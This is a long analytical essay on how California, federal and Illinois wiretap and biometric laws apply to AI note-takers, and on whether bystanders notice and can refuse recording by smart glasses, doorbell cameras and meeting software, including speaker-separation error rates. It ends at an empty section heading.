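Courts start from two older California cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own telephone call and later played the tape to other people. The court held that section 631 did not apply, because a person cannot secretly listen to his own conversation. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked somebody to listen in while she spoke to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that the husband could sue the listener, even though the woman had asked for the listening. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from letting an unannounced "second auditor", whether a person or a machine, hear it live.

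An AI note-taker resembles both a tool and another listener. Someone in the conversation uses it, as they would a tape recorder, but it usually sends the words to another company while people are still speaking.

Under the extension test, the service is a tool unless its provider uses the data for its own purposes. The leading case is *Graham v. Noom* (2021). FullStory supplied software that let Noom replay visitors' clicks and keystrokes on Noom's website. The court treated FullStory as an extension of Noom because it stored the data for Noom to analyse, and nobody alleged that FullStory used the data for anything else.

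The capability test is stricter and makes the company a listener if it *could* use the data for itself. A court adopted it in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a case about similar software. The judge pointed out that section 631 already has a separate clause on using intercepted information, which would add nothing if a company had to use the information to count as a listener. The court in *Ribas* also hadn't asked what the listener meant to do with what he heard.

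| What the company does with the audio | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Never receives it, because the software runs on the user's device | Tool | Tool |
| Receives it and uses it only for the customer | Tool | Listener, if the company could reuse it |
| Trains its own models on it | Listener | Listener |

The facts of *Ribas* are awkward for the extension test because the listener was acting for one of the parties, and that didn't protect him. Supporters of the test have to argue that a machine that only stores sound differs from a person who understands it. That is harder to argue for software that summarises a call and rates the caller's mood.

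The capability test is too broad. A company that stores voicemail or hosts video calls can usually access their contents. Taken literally, the test treats that company as an eavesdropper even if it has never looked at its customers' data and has promised never to.

### Verizon, Domino's and AT&T

Federal judges in California have recently preferred the capability test. In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, a man who had called Verizon's customer service sued Google, whose software can answer callers itself or assist a human agent. The judge dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it, then let the case proceed in February 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the court followed *Javier* in finding it enough that Google had the "capability" to use the calls for its own benefit. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warns businesses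 that a plaintiff may not have to show actual use.

*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a case about a pizza order, raised the same question. Judge Susan Illston also chose the capability test, but the facts she relied on concerned actual use. ConverseNow said on its website that processing millions of conversations a month made its "self-learning system" evolve faster, and its privacy policy allowed it to use customers' information to improve its products and advertisements.

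In an unusual second defence, ConverseNow claimed to be a party to the conversation because Domino's routed the calls to ConverseNow's servers and ConverseNow's software spoke to the customers. Illston answered that the customers believed they were talking to Domino's.

Her opinion also describes *Yockey v. Salesforce*, in which one court considered two complaints about the same chat service. Even under the capability test, the court found the first complaint insufficient because the plaintiffs had not suggested that Salesforce could do more with the chats than pass them to its client. The plaintiffs then added details of how Salesforce trained its AI models on the chats, and the second complaint succeeded. Plaintiffs who allege only that a company stores a conversation have generally lost.

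In November 2025, Judge Hernán Vera allowed AT&T subscribers to go ahead with a suit against Invoca, a company that records and analyses AT&T's customer calls (Bloomberg Law, *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls*, 2025). *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) explains that the court acknowledged the split between the tests and adopted "mere capability", but also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged actual use. The ConverseNow and Invoca cases would therefore probably have gone ahead under either test.

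State judges are free to disagree with federal trial courts about California law. In *Marc Dranchak vs Invoca Inc* (2026), the Superior Court of Santa Barbara tentatively ruled for Invoca in July but gave the plaintiff a chance to amend the complaint.

A company's capability alone may also not be enough for anyone to sue it in federal court, where plaintiffs must have suffered a concrete injury. In July 2026 a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a case about Google's decision to switch on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs alleged that Gemini could access their private messages but identified no personal information that it had actually accessed (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). They have since amended their complaint.

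### The Otter.ai case

Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai in August 2025 after another participant's Otter software recorded him on a call. He never had an Otter account. The court combined his case with three others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*.

ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the combined complaint, in which the plaintiffs allege that Otter's assistant automatically joins Zoom, Teams and Google Meet meetings, transcribes them, takes screenshots and computes voiceprints, which it uses to recognise speakers across meetings. They say Otter does this without notifying the participants or getting their consent, and trains its speech recognition and other AI models on the results. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), the assistant also joins meetings that the account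 holder has declined.

Otter's privacy policy leaves it to account holders to get consent from their "co-workers, friends or other third parties". The plaintiffs answer that few participants see this policy. They also had to combine two passages to find out how long Otter keeps a conversation. One allows Otter to keep data for as long as its purposes require, and the other lists training, which has no obvious end, among those purposes.

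Otter asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it merely provided a service at the host's direction and that nobody had suffered a concrete injury, according to the law firm Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Judge Eumi Lee ruled on 13 August 2026. She found that people could be injured when somebody records, transcribes and keeps their private conversations without consent, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* gives the fullest account of the outcome for each claim.

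| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Continues |
| California wiretapping law | Main claim continues for every California plaintiff |
| Illinois biometric law | Continues |
| Invasion of privacy | Continues only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |
| Federal and California computer-access laws | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs showed no loss that those laws recognise |

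Lee let the plaintiffs amend most of what she dismissed.

The allegation that Otter kept the conversations to train its own models was central to the wiretapping claims. Lee concluded that Otter could plausibly be an independent interceptor, because the host's request for a transcript doesn't explain that use. If Otter had only supplied the transcript, its tape-recorder argument would have been strong.

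The order, like the ConverseNow ruling, only assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Otter can still contest what its software does. Some commentary overstates the order, such as Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), which reports that the court held Otter to be a third-party eavesdropper. Dinzeo's *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (2026) more accurately describes the ruling as opening the door to treating Otter as an eavesdropper.

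The plaintiffs fared worse when they had to show that a particular conversation was private. Clifford Chance explains that calling it "private" or "sensitive" wasn't enough, and that they had to give some detail of what was said. That is uncomfortable for someone suing because a company learned what she said. She needn't reveal much, though, since mentioning a medical provider seems to have been enough.

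### When one person's consent is not enough under federal law

Under the federal Wiretap Act, one participant can consent to an outsider listening, so Otter would ordinarily need only the host's permission even if it counts as a separate listener. The Act's crime-or-tort exception removes this protection if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort, and the plaintiffs argue that Otter's purpose was tortious.

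But the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, requires a criminal or tortious purpose beyond the interception itself, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Without that requirement, any recording that broke a state's all-party rule would also break federal law, and the federal one-party rule would have no effect in those states.

A later misuse of the recording is a better candidate. If a burglar taps a phone to learn when a family will be away, the burglary is plainly separate from the tapping. Training is less clear, because Otter could say that its purpose was to improve a product, even if a court later decides that it wronged people in doing so. The plaintiffs can reply that a company that deliberately takes people's words without permission has a wrongful purpose, whatever it hopes to earn. According to O'Connell, Lee found their theory plausible, which leaves the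 argument for a later stage.

A lot of money depends on the answer. O'Connell puts federal damages at $10,000 per violation or $100 a day, whichever is greater, compared with $5,000 per violation in California. The federal law also applies nationwide. Without it, plaintiffs outside California would have to persuade the court that California's statute protects them.

### A note-taker that nobody sees

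That problem is acute in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, which a Florida woman filed in the same federal district in July 2026. Granola transcribes sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, without sending a bot into the meeting, and says it does not save the audio. Its website promised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

Granola can post a notice in the meeting chat or add a watermark to the user's video, but both are off by default. On its free and business plans, it also uses anonymised data from meetings to improve its models unless the user turns this off. Barnes & Thornburg report that Granola admits it can't extract data from a model once training is complete.

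In one respect Granola is more like a tape recorder than Otter is, because it captures sound on the user's machine and doesn't join the call. But it is worse for everyone else in the meeting because they can't see it, while someone who sees Otter's bot in the list of participants can ask about it or leave. Whether a service is a tool and whether people can see it are separate questions. People may see a bot without knowing that its owner trains on every conversation. An invisible program that keeps everything on one laptop is probably a mere tool under section 631, but a user in California who runs it secretly in a confidential meeting may still break the all-party rule.

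Not saving the audio may do little to protect Granola. O'Connell points out that California's law forbids learning the contents of a conversation, so the live transcript itself can be the violation. Anonymising the data helps the people in the meeting by making them harder to identify later, but it doesn't affect the extension test, because the company is still using their words for itself.

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States whom Granola recorded. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a claim by someone who never used the product as a new kind of class action. Such a claimant has a real complaint about training, because only the account holder can turn it off.

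### The dentist's telephone

The clearest win for an AI service came in Illinois, in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026). Megan Lisota had called her dental clinic for appointments. Nobody had told her that the clinic's phone system, provided by RingCentral, used AI to transcribe and summarise calls and analyse callers' tone. She sued RingCentral and Heartland, the company that had arranged the service, under only the federal Wiretap Act.

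The Act exempts listening by a provider of an electronic communication service "in the ordinary course of its business". Courts disagree about how far this exception extends. Some apply it to anything that serves a provider's legitimate business purposes, while others require a link between the listening and the provider's ability to deliver its service. Judge Lindsay Jenkins found that RingCentral met even the narrower test because it sold an "AI-powered business communications platform" and could not deliver one without listening to the calls.

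Lisota objected that RingCentral also used the calls to refine its AI for other customers. Jenkins considered this at least "incidental" to the service. She distinguished it from earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had scanned private messages to target advertising, reasoning that training maintains and improves a service, whereas advertising pays for it.

The judge dismissed the case in January 2026 but let Lisota try again. Becker's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* reports that she dismissed it for good in July. Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO* reports that Lisota had argued the defendants' reading left the exception without any limit, and that the judge replied that the facts fell well within the existing exception.

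Lisota's worry seems justified. Jenkins based her account of RingCentral's business largely on the company's marketing, as quoted in the complaint. On that approach, the more listening a provider advertises, the more falls within its ordinary course of business. The clinic's patients didn't choose RingCentral and probably never saw its advertisements.

But the exception has limits. Lisota accepted that RingCentral was a communication provider, comparable to a telephone company. A note-taker that joins a meeting on somebody else's video service carries no calls, so it may not qualify. The exception also exists only in federal law, so Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs to sue in states whose own wiretapping laws they can use.

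In another new case, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman alleges that she called a Chipotle restaurant and that SoundHound's voice agent answered, transcribed the call and kept her details to improve its models. Bleicher and Landis note that her lawyers quote SoundHound's privacy policy, which says the company uses conversations to improve its services. A similar statement helped RingCentral show in Illinois that training was part of its business, but in California it is evidence that SoundHound was listening for its own purposes.

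Thompson heard an announcement that the call "will be recorded", but she argues that it did not disclose that a separate AI company would receive the call. A court may still decide that she had enough warning to hang up. She sued in state court under state law only, probably because federal courts have stricter rules about the injury a plaintiff must show.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, it largely doesn't matter whether the service is a tool or another listener. A company that collects a person's voiceprint must inform her, get her written release and have a policy on how long it keeps the data. A host can't sign the release for colleagues, even if the software is clearly the host's tool.

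Jasper and Michael Walker sued Otter under this law in August 2025. They want to represent everyone whose voiceprint Otter collected in Illinois during the previous five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025). Lee allowed the biometric claims, among others, to continue.

Fireflies.ai, another note-taking company, faces similar suits, including *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp.*, filed in Illinois in December 2025. The plaintiffs allege that its speaker-recognition feature makes voiceprints of participants who never consented. No court had ruled on the merits by August 2026. One likely defence is that the numbers that separate "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" are not a biometric identifier. That defence is more plausible when the software discards its speaker labels after the meeting than when it stores a profile that can recognise the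 person later.

Companies can comply by asking every speaker for a written release, which is slow when the meeting is about to start and some people have no account. Or they can avoid voiceprints and either take speakers' names from the video service or let participants label the speakers.

Fireflies also made a recording that helped someone who hadn't asked for it. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist in New Jersey, lost her job in a remote meeting in February 2025. According to Clifford Chance, the software kept transcribing after she left and then gave her the transcript. In it, one of the others hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued her former employer for sex discrimination in August 2026. Her case may make it harder to describe the software as her former colleagues' tool.

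### Processing only for the user

A service that uses a recording only to give its customer a transcript, then deletes it, is a tool under the extension test. It also passes the capability test only if the company makes reuse impossible or nearly so. Bloomberg Government reports that some courts treat a company as another listener if it keeps either the right or the ability to use meeting data, even if it never does. A company can give up the right by contract but may still have the ability. The safest design therefore keeps the audio on the user's device or encrypts it with a key only the user holds.

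Requiring technical limits on reuse would be a sensible way to reconcile the two tests. The extension test is right that a service becomes another listener when it reuses other people's words. The capability test is also right that someone on a call can't check what a company does on its own servers and shouldn't have to trust its promise.

If this design prevents the company from using a colleague's words, his remaining moral complaints are against the user who recorded him, and he can take them up with her. He might object that she recorded him secretly or is keeping the transcript for years. But if the company trains on the conversation, he also has a complaint against a business he never dealt with, and the user's consent doesn't settle it.

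Companies will object that they need to reuse some data to fix errors. A transcription service is still working for a team when it learns the team's product names from its meetings, but not when it uses those meetings to improve a model for thousands of other customers. Jenkins's reasoning would excuse both. To improve the model for other customers, the company can pay volunteers for recordings in which everybody has agreed.

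A ban on live listening would be a weaker safeguard. Section 631 covers messages in transit, and the decision in *Ribas* depended on someone hearing a call as it happened. If a host records a meeting and uploads the file an hour later, the company may therefore fall outside that section, though other rules may still forbid the recording. The company gets the same words either way and can train on them just as easily.

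A company that does want to train on meetings has to ask the people in them. ZwillGen advises companies to get that consent themselves or to design the product so that nobody can use it without getting consent. A privacy policy that passes the duty to the customer does neither. The company also needs a reliable record of the answers. In two California lawsuits that Farley and Saladrigas describe, patients allege that AI software recorded their medical appointments without consent and then wrote in the appointment notes that they had agreed.

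## Whether bystanders notice recording and can refuse it

The announcement rule and the veto both treat silence as consent, which assumes that people notice a recording and feel able to refuse it. If either assumption is false, silence is not evidence of consent, just as a note in a medical file that a patient agreed to recording is not evidence if nobody asked her. How often people notice and feel able to refuse is an empirical question, and the answer differs greatly between a video call and a crowded street.

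### Seeing the light

Camera glasses usually signal that they are recording with a small light on the frame. In a study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, 15 wearers kept diaries for two weeks. They reported that glare, distance and crowds could hide the light, and that people unfamiliar with the glasses might not know what it meant, which left the wearers to explain it. Gao and colleagues, who summarise the study, point out that it did not measure how often bystanders notice the light. Wearers can't easily judge this, because people who never notice the camera have no reason to ask about it.

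A cover over the lens may work better than a status light. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Koelle and colleagues, which found that status lights were often too subtle and that participants strongly preferred a physical shutter. Someone who can't make out a closed shutter will also assume that the camera might be on, whereas someone who misses a light may wrongly conclude that nobody is filming. Neither signal helps a person who doesn't realise that the glasses contain a camera, and sleek frames make that mistake easy.

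Even if everybody noticed a recording light, they couldn't tell from it whether a video stays on the wearer's phone or goes to a company that trains its models on it. One proposed design uses white for video, green for AI analysis and orange for livestreaming, but passers-by would have to learn the code. Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 102 people, many of whom didn't know that such devices may infer a person's physical or mental state.

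### What people say they would do

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 293 people in mainland China to imagine someone nearby filming with camera glasses in six scenes: a street with travel companions, a shopping mall, an office meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Another 232 people, recruited mainly from enthusiast groups and brand communities, imagined wearing the glasses. Everyone first read an introduction that explained the recording light, so the answers can't show who would have noticed it without being told.

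The bystanders chose what they would do if they discovered the recording, and could pick more than one response.

| Response | Lowest and highest share across the six scenes |
|---|---|
| Try to avoid the camera | 52–80% |
| Show discomfort without words | 31–51% |
| Ask the wearer to stop | 26–51% |
| Ask the wearer to delete the footage | 31–39% |
| Complain to the authorities | 0–13% |
| Do nothing | 10–35% |

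Wang and colleagues report that 65–90% of bystanders would take defensive action across six scenes, though their abstract describes the range as applying to sensitive settings. The 65% is from the office meeting, where the other 35% would do nothing. The range also includes people who would only try to stay out of the picture.

Stepping out of the picture doesn't veto the recording. Someone who turns her back at a party may keep her face off the video, but the microphone still picks up her voice, and a rule that treats silence as agreement would count her as agreeing. No more than 51% would ask the wearer to stop in any scene.

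Those people had already discovered the recording. If half of the people who mind noticed the glasses, and half of those spoke up, three quarters of the people who mind would still end up on video, even if every wearer stopped when asked.

Real bystanders may well be more timid than this. It is easier to confront an imaginary stranger than a real one, and the researchers warn that people may give answers that make them look good. About 93% of the bystanders were 35 or younger, and more than 80% had a degree. All lived in one country, where camera glasses are selling fast. The researchers suggest that people in more collectivist cultures may treat privacy more as a social matter, so the figures may not carry over to Germany or the United States. It is hard to say whether they would be higher or lower there.

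### What wearers would offer

The wearers considered filming reasonable in every scene. Their average rating was 5.92 out of 7 for the street and 4.17 for the gym, just above the midpoint. Across all scenes, bystanders' privacy concern averaged 5.07, while wearers' concern about affecting other people's privacy averaged 4.59.

The researchers also compared what bystanders wanted with what wearers would do on ten practices, such as explaining the purpose of a recording, blurring faces or deleting the footage after a while. Over all six scenes, the two groups differed significantly on only two practices, both central to any consent rule. Wearers were less willing to ask first, or to say whether the footage would be shared, than bystanders wanted them to be. The gaps were widest in the gym, at 0.81 points for asking first and 1.04 for saying whether the footage would be shared.

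The size of these gaps in practice is hard to know. Bystanders rated how much they needed something, while wearers rated how willing they were to provide it, so the difference between the two ratings doesn't measure anything. A wearer who rates her willingness at 5 might ask for permission every time.

The wearers agreed in general terms that they should get consent before recording and that they would stop or adjust if people objected, averaging 5.98 out of 7 on the two statements. Agreeing in a survey is easy, though, and the wearers in the diary study found it a burden to explain themselves to people.

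Fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses. Wearers who knew the glasses better worried less about other people's privacy, while bystanders' concern varied much less with familiarity. If owning the glasses makes people worry less about filming others, the gap between wearers' and bystanders' concern will grow as more people buy them. But people who already worry less may be more likely to buy them.

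Only 6% of bystanders and 19% of wearers thought the light was enough on its own. Among wearers, 60% favoured telling people aloud, compared with 35% of bystanders. Bystanders were more likely than wearers to favour a sound from the glasses (72%) and an alert on their own phones (41%), neither of which relies on the wearer remembering or choosing to tell people.

### Twelve protections

Wang and colleagues then interviewed ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer who studies how people use technology and a camera-glasses user. The pairs judged twelve protections from descriptions, pictures and mock-ups, and Wang's team grouped their objections into four trade-offs.

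| Trade-off | Protections | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility or disruption | Ring of lights, sound alerts, outward-facing display, broadcast to nearby phones | People miss a subtle signal, and an obvious one is embarrassing |
| Empowerment or burden | Gestures, wearable markers, broadcast preferences, permission requests by phone | Bystanders have to defend themselves against a risk that the wearer created |
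| Protection or autonomy | Automatic face blurring, automatic shutdown in sensitive places | The glasses lose battery life and block some legitimate filming |
| Accountability or exposure | Watermarks that identify the device, face matching on platforms | Wearers must register their real names, and bystanders must hand over their faces |

Permission requests show the second trade-off best. The glasses users rated them 5.8 out of 7 for protecting privacy but 2.6 for convenience. One user said he might meet a hundred people at a tourist site and would miss the moment he wanted to film while asking them all. Another thought it simpler for bystanders to tell the wearer not to film them. That is simpler for the wearer, but at most about half of the bystanders surveyed said they would do it.

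For public places, 80% of the interviewees chose the ring of lights, and none of the glasses users chose gestures. One interviewed researcher said anything more elaborate would be too burdensome around so many people. The preference for lights doesn't show that they work, since most survey respondents did not consider the existing lights sufficient.

For gyms and changing rooms, 60–70% chose automatic shutdown, which was also rated the most protective overall. It would be difficult to build, because GPS can't distinguish one floor from another. The owner of a place can do something similar with a sign on the door. Corbett and colleagues recount that bars banned Google Glass, early smart glasses released in 2013, although a light came on when it filmed. A ban protects customers who wouldn't have noticed the light, and none of them has to confront a wearer.

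The interviews are also limited because the researchers recruited nobody to speak as a bystander. The researchers propose, but have not built, glasses that recognise their surroundings and adapt, for example by showing a light in a park, making an announcement in a meeting and switching off in a changing room. The glasses' value to bystanders would depend on whether they classified each place correctly and whether the wearer could override them.

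### When the wearer doesn't know either

A wearer can't warn others about a recording he doesn't know is happening. In October 2026 a user of Meta's AI glasses sued the company in a federal court in California. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports his allegation that the glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the wake phrase that activates them. The case relies on California's wiretapping law and seeks $5,000 per violation, and Meta says it has resolved the issue, according to *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026). The court has not certified a class, and the user's allegations remain unproven. But Meta admitted that its glasses had been recording without the wake phrase, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026).

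If the allegation is true, it is also a problem for one-party consent, because the wearer, whose consent was supposed to be enough, had not started the recording. Meta could reply that he accepted its terms when he set up the glasses, but that would treat one click as consent to record conversations he did not know the glasses were capturing. The proposed class consists of Californians who bought the glasses, so it leaves out the people they were talking to.

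In a separate case, dozens of consumers allege that Meta secretly stores private videos from its glasses to train AI models, and on 31 August 2026 they added claims on behalf of bystanders (Law360, *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*). They also allege that footage went to contractors at Sama, a company in Nairobi (The News International, *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them*, 2026). If that is true, even a person who saw the recording light and was happy to appear in a friend's video would not have known that strangers might watch it.

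### Speaking up in a meeting

Recording is much easier to notice in a meeting, provided that the AI note-taker appears in the list of participants, as Otter's does, and doesn't run unseen on somebody's laptop, as Granola can. But objecting in front of colleagues is difficult.

In Wang and colleagues' survey, 35% of bystanders said they would do nothing if a colleague filmed a meeting to write up the minutes, compared with 10–15% in the other five scenes. The researchers suggest this is because people expect somebody to document a meeting and because workplace relationships may discourage resistance. Silence is close to consent if people stay silent because minutes are normal, but not if they are afraid of seeming difficult.

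The first explanation has some support, since the meeting was one of only two scenes in which bystanders were not significantly more concerned than wearers. But the scene involved colleagues, and the researchers did not vary their rank, so the 35% may be too low for a meeting in which the manager switches on the recorder. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a manager start the recording in some meetings and a junior colleague in others, then ask everyone privately whether they minded.

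How well a veto works depends heavily on how many unwilling people speak up. In the earlier model of six-person meetings, if half of them speak up, 18% of meetings still record someone who minds. If only a quarter do, the share rises to 29%.

Rank affects the consequences of refusing to be recorded, as well as whether people dare to refuse. An employee can't walk out of her own performance review, and if she asks her manager to turn off the note-taker, the manager may wonder what she plans to say. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which is doubtful when the person asking decides her pay. The manager's announcement of the recording still helps, because she can be careful about what she says and ask for a copy, but it doesn't show that she agreed.

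Letting people refuse recording in private would help in a larger meeting, but not when someone meets alone with their manager, who would know who refused.

A medical visit also involves two people, and the patient needs the doctor's help. In Wang and colleagues' hospital scene, a stranger wore the glasses, so we can't tell from it how patients would react to a doctor's note-taker. About 11% of bystanders would have complained to the authorities, one of the highest shares in the study, perhaps because a hospital has staff to complain to. A patient is in a weaker position if the doctor is recording, because she may worry that refusing will annoy him or use up part of a short appointment.

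A clinic can require explicit consent because refusal causes it little trouble. Doctors wrote their own notes long before note-taking software existed. Before the appointment, a receptionist could take a minute to ask for consent, explain what the software company keeps, and make clear that the doctor will see the patient either way.

### Cameras at the front door

Doorbell cameras film visitors, couriers and neighbours, and the companies that sell them mostly leave it to the owner to tell those people. Liu and colleagues read the privacy policies of 20 leading brands of video doorbell and home camera. All 20 explained what data the company collects from customers, what control customers have and how the company stores the data. Eleven clearly acknowledged that a camera may record other people, five did so partly, and four did not. (Liu and colleagues describe the brands that mention this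 as a minority, but their own table lists eleven.)

None of the 20 policies gave bystanders an adequate way to learn about the recording, object to it or seek redress. Liu and colleagues rated eight as partly adequate and twelve as offering nothing. Even the partly adequate rating is generous, since Google's policy for its Nest cameras received it for telling owners that they might need to put up a notice or get visitors' consent.

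Several companies hold the device's owner responsible. Google tells Nest owners that "You (not Nest) are responsible" for complying with the law. EZVIZ makes its customers warrant that they have approval from anyone whose information they submit, though a householder could hardly get a courier's approval before the doorbell films him approaching. Amazon's Ring treats the owner as the data controller under European law and itself as a processor acting on the owner's behalf.

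The owner often bears some legal responsibility. After *Ryneš*, Europeans whose cameras cover a public pavement have to justify the filming to the people they film. But the policies seldom explain how to do that, and most owners have never heard of the case. Liu and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply warning stickers, let owners mark areas that the camera won't record, and mask neighbouring property automatically. A company that designed the camera and stores the footage can do these things much more easily than each customer can.

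A privacy policy is also a poor place to warn bystanders, since a courier doesn't know which brand of doorbell he is about to press. The study covers only what companies wrote in English, so a camera may have decent safeguards even if its brand's policy doesn't mention bystanders. Amazon owns both Ring and Blink, but only Ring's policy mentioned bystanders.

Bystanders also tend not to benefit from legal remedies when recordings are misused. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Ring after finding that employees and contractors could watch customers' videos without consent. Neighbours and visitors appeared in such videos too, but Liu and colleagues observe that the direct benefits of these remedies almost always go to customers.

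### Where notice can stand in for consent

The evidence supports treating notice as consent in only a few settings, and only if refusing would cost the person little.

| Setting | Would people notice? | What would refusing cost? | Can notice count as consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced sales call | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Meeting of equals with a visible note-taker | Usually, except for latecomers | Some awkwardness | Yes for minutes, if the host invites objections |
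| Meeting that a manager records | Usually | Possibly her standing at work | No |
| Medical visit | Only if somebody tells her | Possibly the doctor's goodwill | No |
| Street or shop | Often not | A confrontation with a stranger | No |
| Gym or changing room | Often not | A confrontation, possibly while undressed | No, and the camera should be off |
| Visit to a home with a signposted camera | Usually | The visit | For guests, but not for couriers |
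| House opposite a doorbell camera | Perhaps | Moving house | No |

The entries for noticing are judgments, because none of these studies measured how often people detect a device they have not been told about. Better indicator lights could change some entries, but not those for the manager's meeting or the house opposite, where people may know about the recording and still be unable to avoid it.

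Some recording can still be acceptable in a setting with a "no" in the last column. A tourist can film a street, and a householder whose windows keep getting broken can point a camera at the pavement, but they need a justification other than passersby's consent. If walking past counted as consent to being filmed, a company could claim that passersby had also agreed to let it keep the video and train on it. Since it doesn't, the company has to justify each of those uses separately.

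## Whether an AI system can leave out the person who refuses

When someone in a meeting refuses to be recorded, usually either the recording stops for everyone or that person has to leave. If software could delete that person's words and keep the rest, neither would be necessary, and it would matter much less whether the group or the objector had the final say.

Meeting software doesn't yet offer a way to leave out only the person who refuses. In Webex, Cisco's video-meeting service, an organisation can require everyone to agree before a recording, a transcript or the AI assistant starts. Webex's *Explicit consent in meetings* explains that anyone who doesn't agree goes into a read-only mode, in which they can listen. This protects their words only by preventing them from speaking. The requirement is off unless an administrator turns it on, according to Webex's *Require explicit consent before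 meeting attendees are recorded*.

### From sound to transcript

To leave one speaker out, software has to find the speech in a recording, group it by voice, and match each voice to a person who agreed or refused. It then deletes or masks the refuser's speech before transcribing the rest. If a service instead transcribes everything and hides some lines afterwards, the company has already obtained the refuser's words, and it can transcribe them again for as long as it keeps the audio.

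A video-call service could drop the audio of a person who refuses without recognising anybody's voice, because each participant's device sends its own stream. That doesn't help when people share a room and a microphone, or with a program like Granola, which takes the mixed sound from the user's own speakers.

Some systems need no consent check because they remove everybody's words. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) came from a British project that put microphones in three care homes for a year to judge from residents' movements how likely they were to fall. Residents and carers hesitated to agree because the microphones could pick up conversations. Switching off the audio whenever somebody spoke worked badly because a radio could also trigger it. The researchers therefore designed software that removes all speech, including visitors', before the system stores or analyses anything.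 Gao and colleagues describe a less strict approach for glasses, called MeMic, which switches on the microphone only when vibrations show that the wearer is speaking, though it still picks up anyone who talks at the same time. Neither approach suits a team that wants minutes, which have to include what other people said.

### How often speaker separation fails

Engineers call the job of deciding who spoke when "diarization", and they usually measure it with one error rate, counted in seconds of audio:

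error rate = (speech the software missed + noise it took for speech + speech it credited to the wrong person) ÷ total speech

*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 196.6 hours of phone calls, broadcasts and meetings in five languages. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) used office meetings and dinner parties recorded with a single microphone some way from the speakers. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) covers real city meetings.

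| Recordings | Error rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Council-style city meetings | 6.8% or less | *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* |
| School committee and subcommittee meetings, noisier | 17–22% | *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* |
| Calls, broadcasts and meetings, best system | 11.2% | Lanzendörfer and colleagues |
| Office meetings, best system | 18.3% | Vispute and colleagues |
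| The same office meetings with added noise | 29.5% | Vispute and colleagues |
| Dinner parties, best system | 68.2% | Vispute and colleagues |

The system that had an error rate of 11.2% in the 2025 test had one of 25.4% on the office meetings. Lanzendörfer and colleagues ignored errors within a quarter of a second of a change of speaker, while Vispute and colleagues counted every error, and the office meetings had more people talking over each other. A company's advertised error rate therefore means little without the test conditions. Two research assistants who labelled the same city meetings differed by about 15%, so the job is hard even for people.

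The error rate also doesn't measure how much of a refuser's speech ends up in the transcript. If the software transcribes only speech it assigns to people who agreed, failing to detect her speech usually protects her, because that speech is never transcribed. Her speech is transcribed when the software credits it to a colleague who agreed, or when they talk at once and the software detects only him.

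Software that identifies who is speaking does worst when people talk over each other. *Speech Language Models for Full-Meeting Speaker Diarization* (2026) reports an error rate of 12.26% where one person spoke and 46.01% where several did, mostly because the software missed a voice. In *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026), the error on business meetings fell from 13.7% to 6.6% once the researchers supplied the true number of people speaking at each moment. In the English business meetings that Lanzendörfer and colleagues used, about 16% of the speech overlapped. At that rate, if someone who refuses talks for ten minutes, more than a minute and a half of their speech overlaps with somebody else's.

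A cautious program could delete every stretch in which the refuser overlaps with a colleague, but that would delete the colleague's words too. Vispute and colleagues tested a more extreme version on 20 office meetings, discarding all overlapping speech instead of separating the voices. The share of words that were wrong, missing or attributed to the wrong speaker rose from 34% to 55%. Deleting only one person's overlaps would raise it less.

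### Removing one speaker on request

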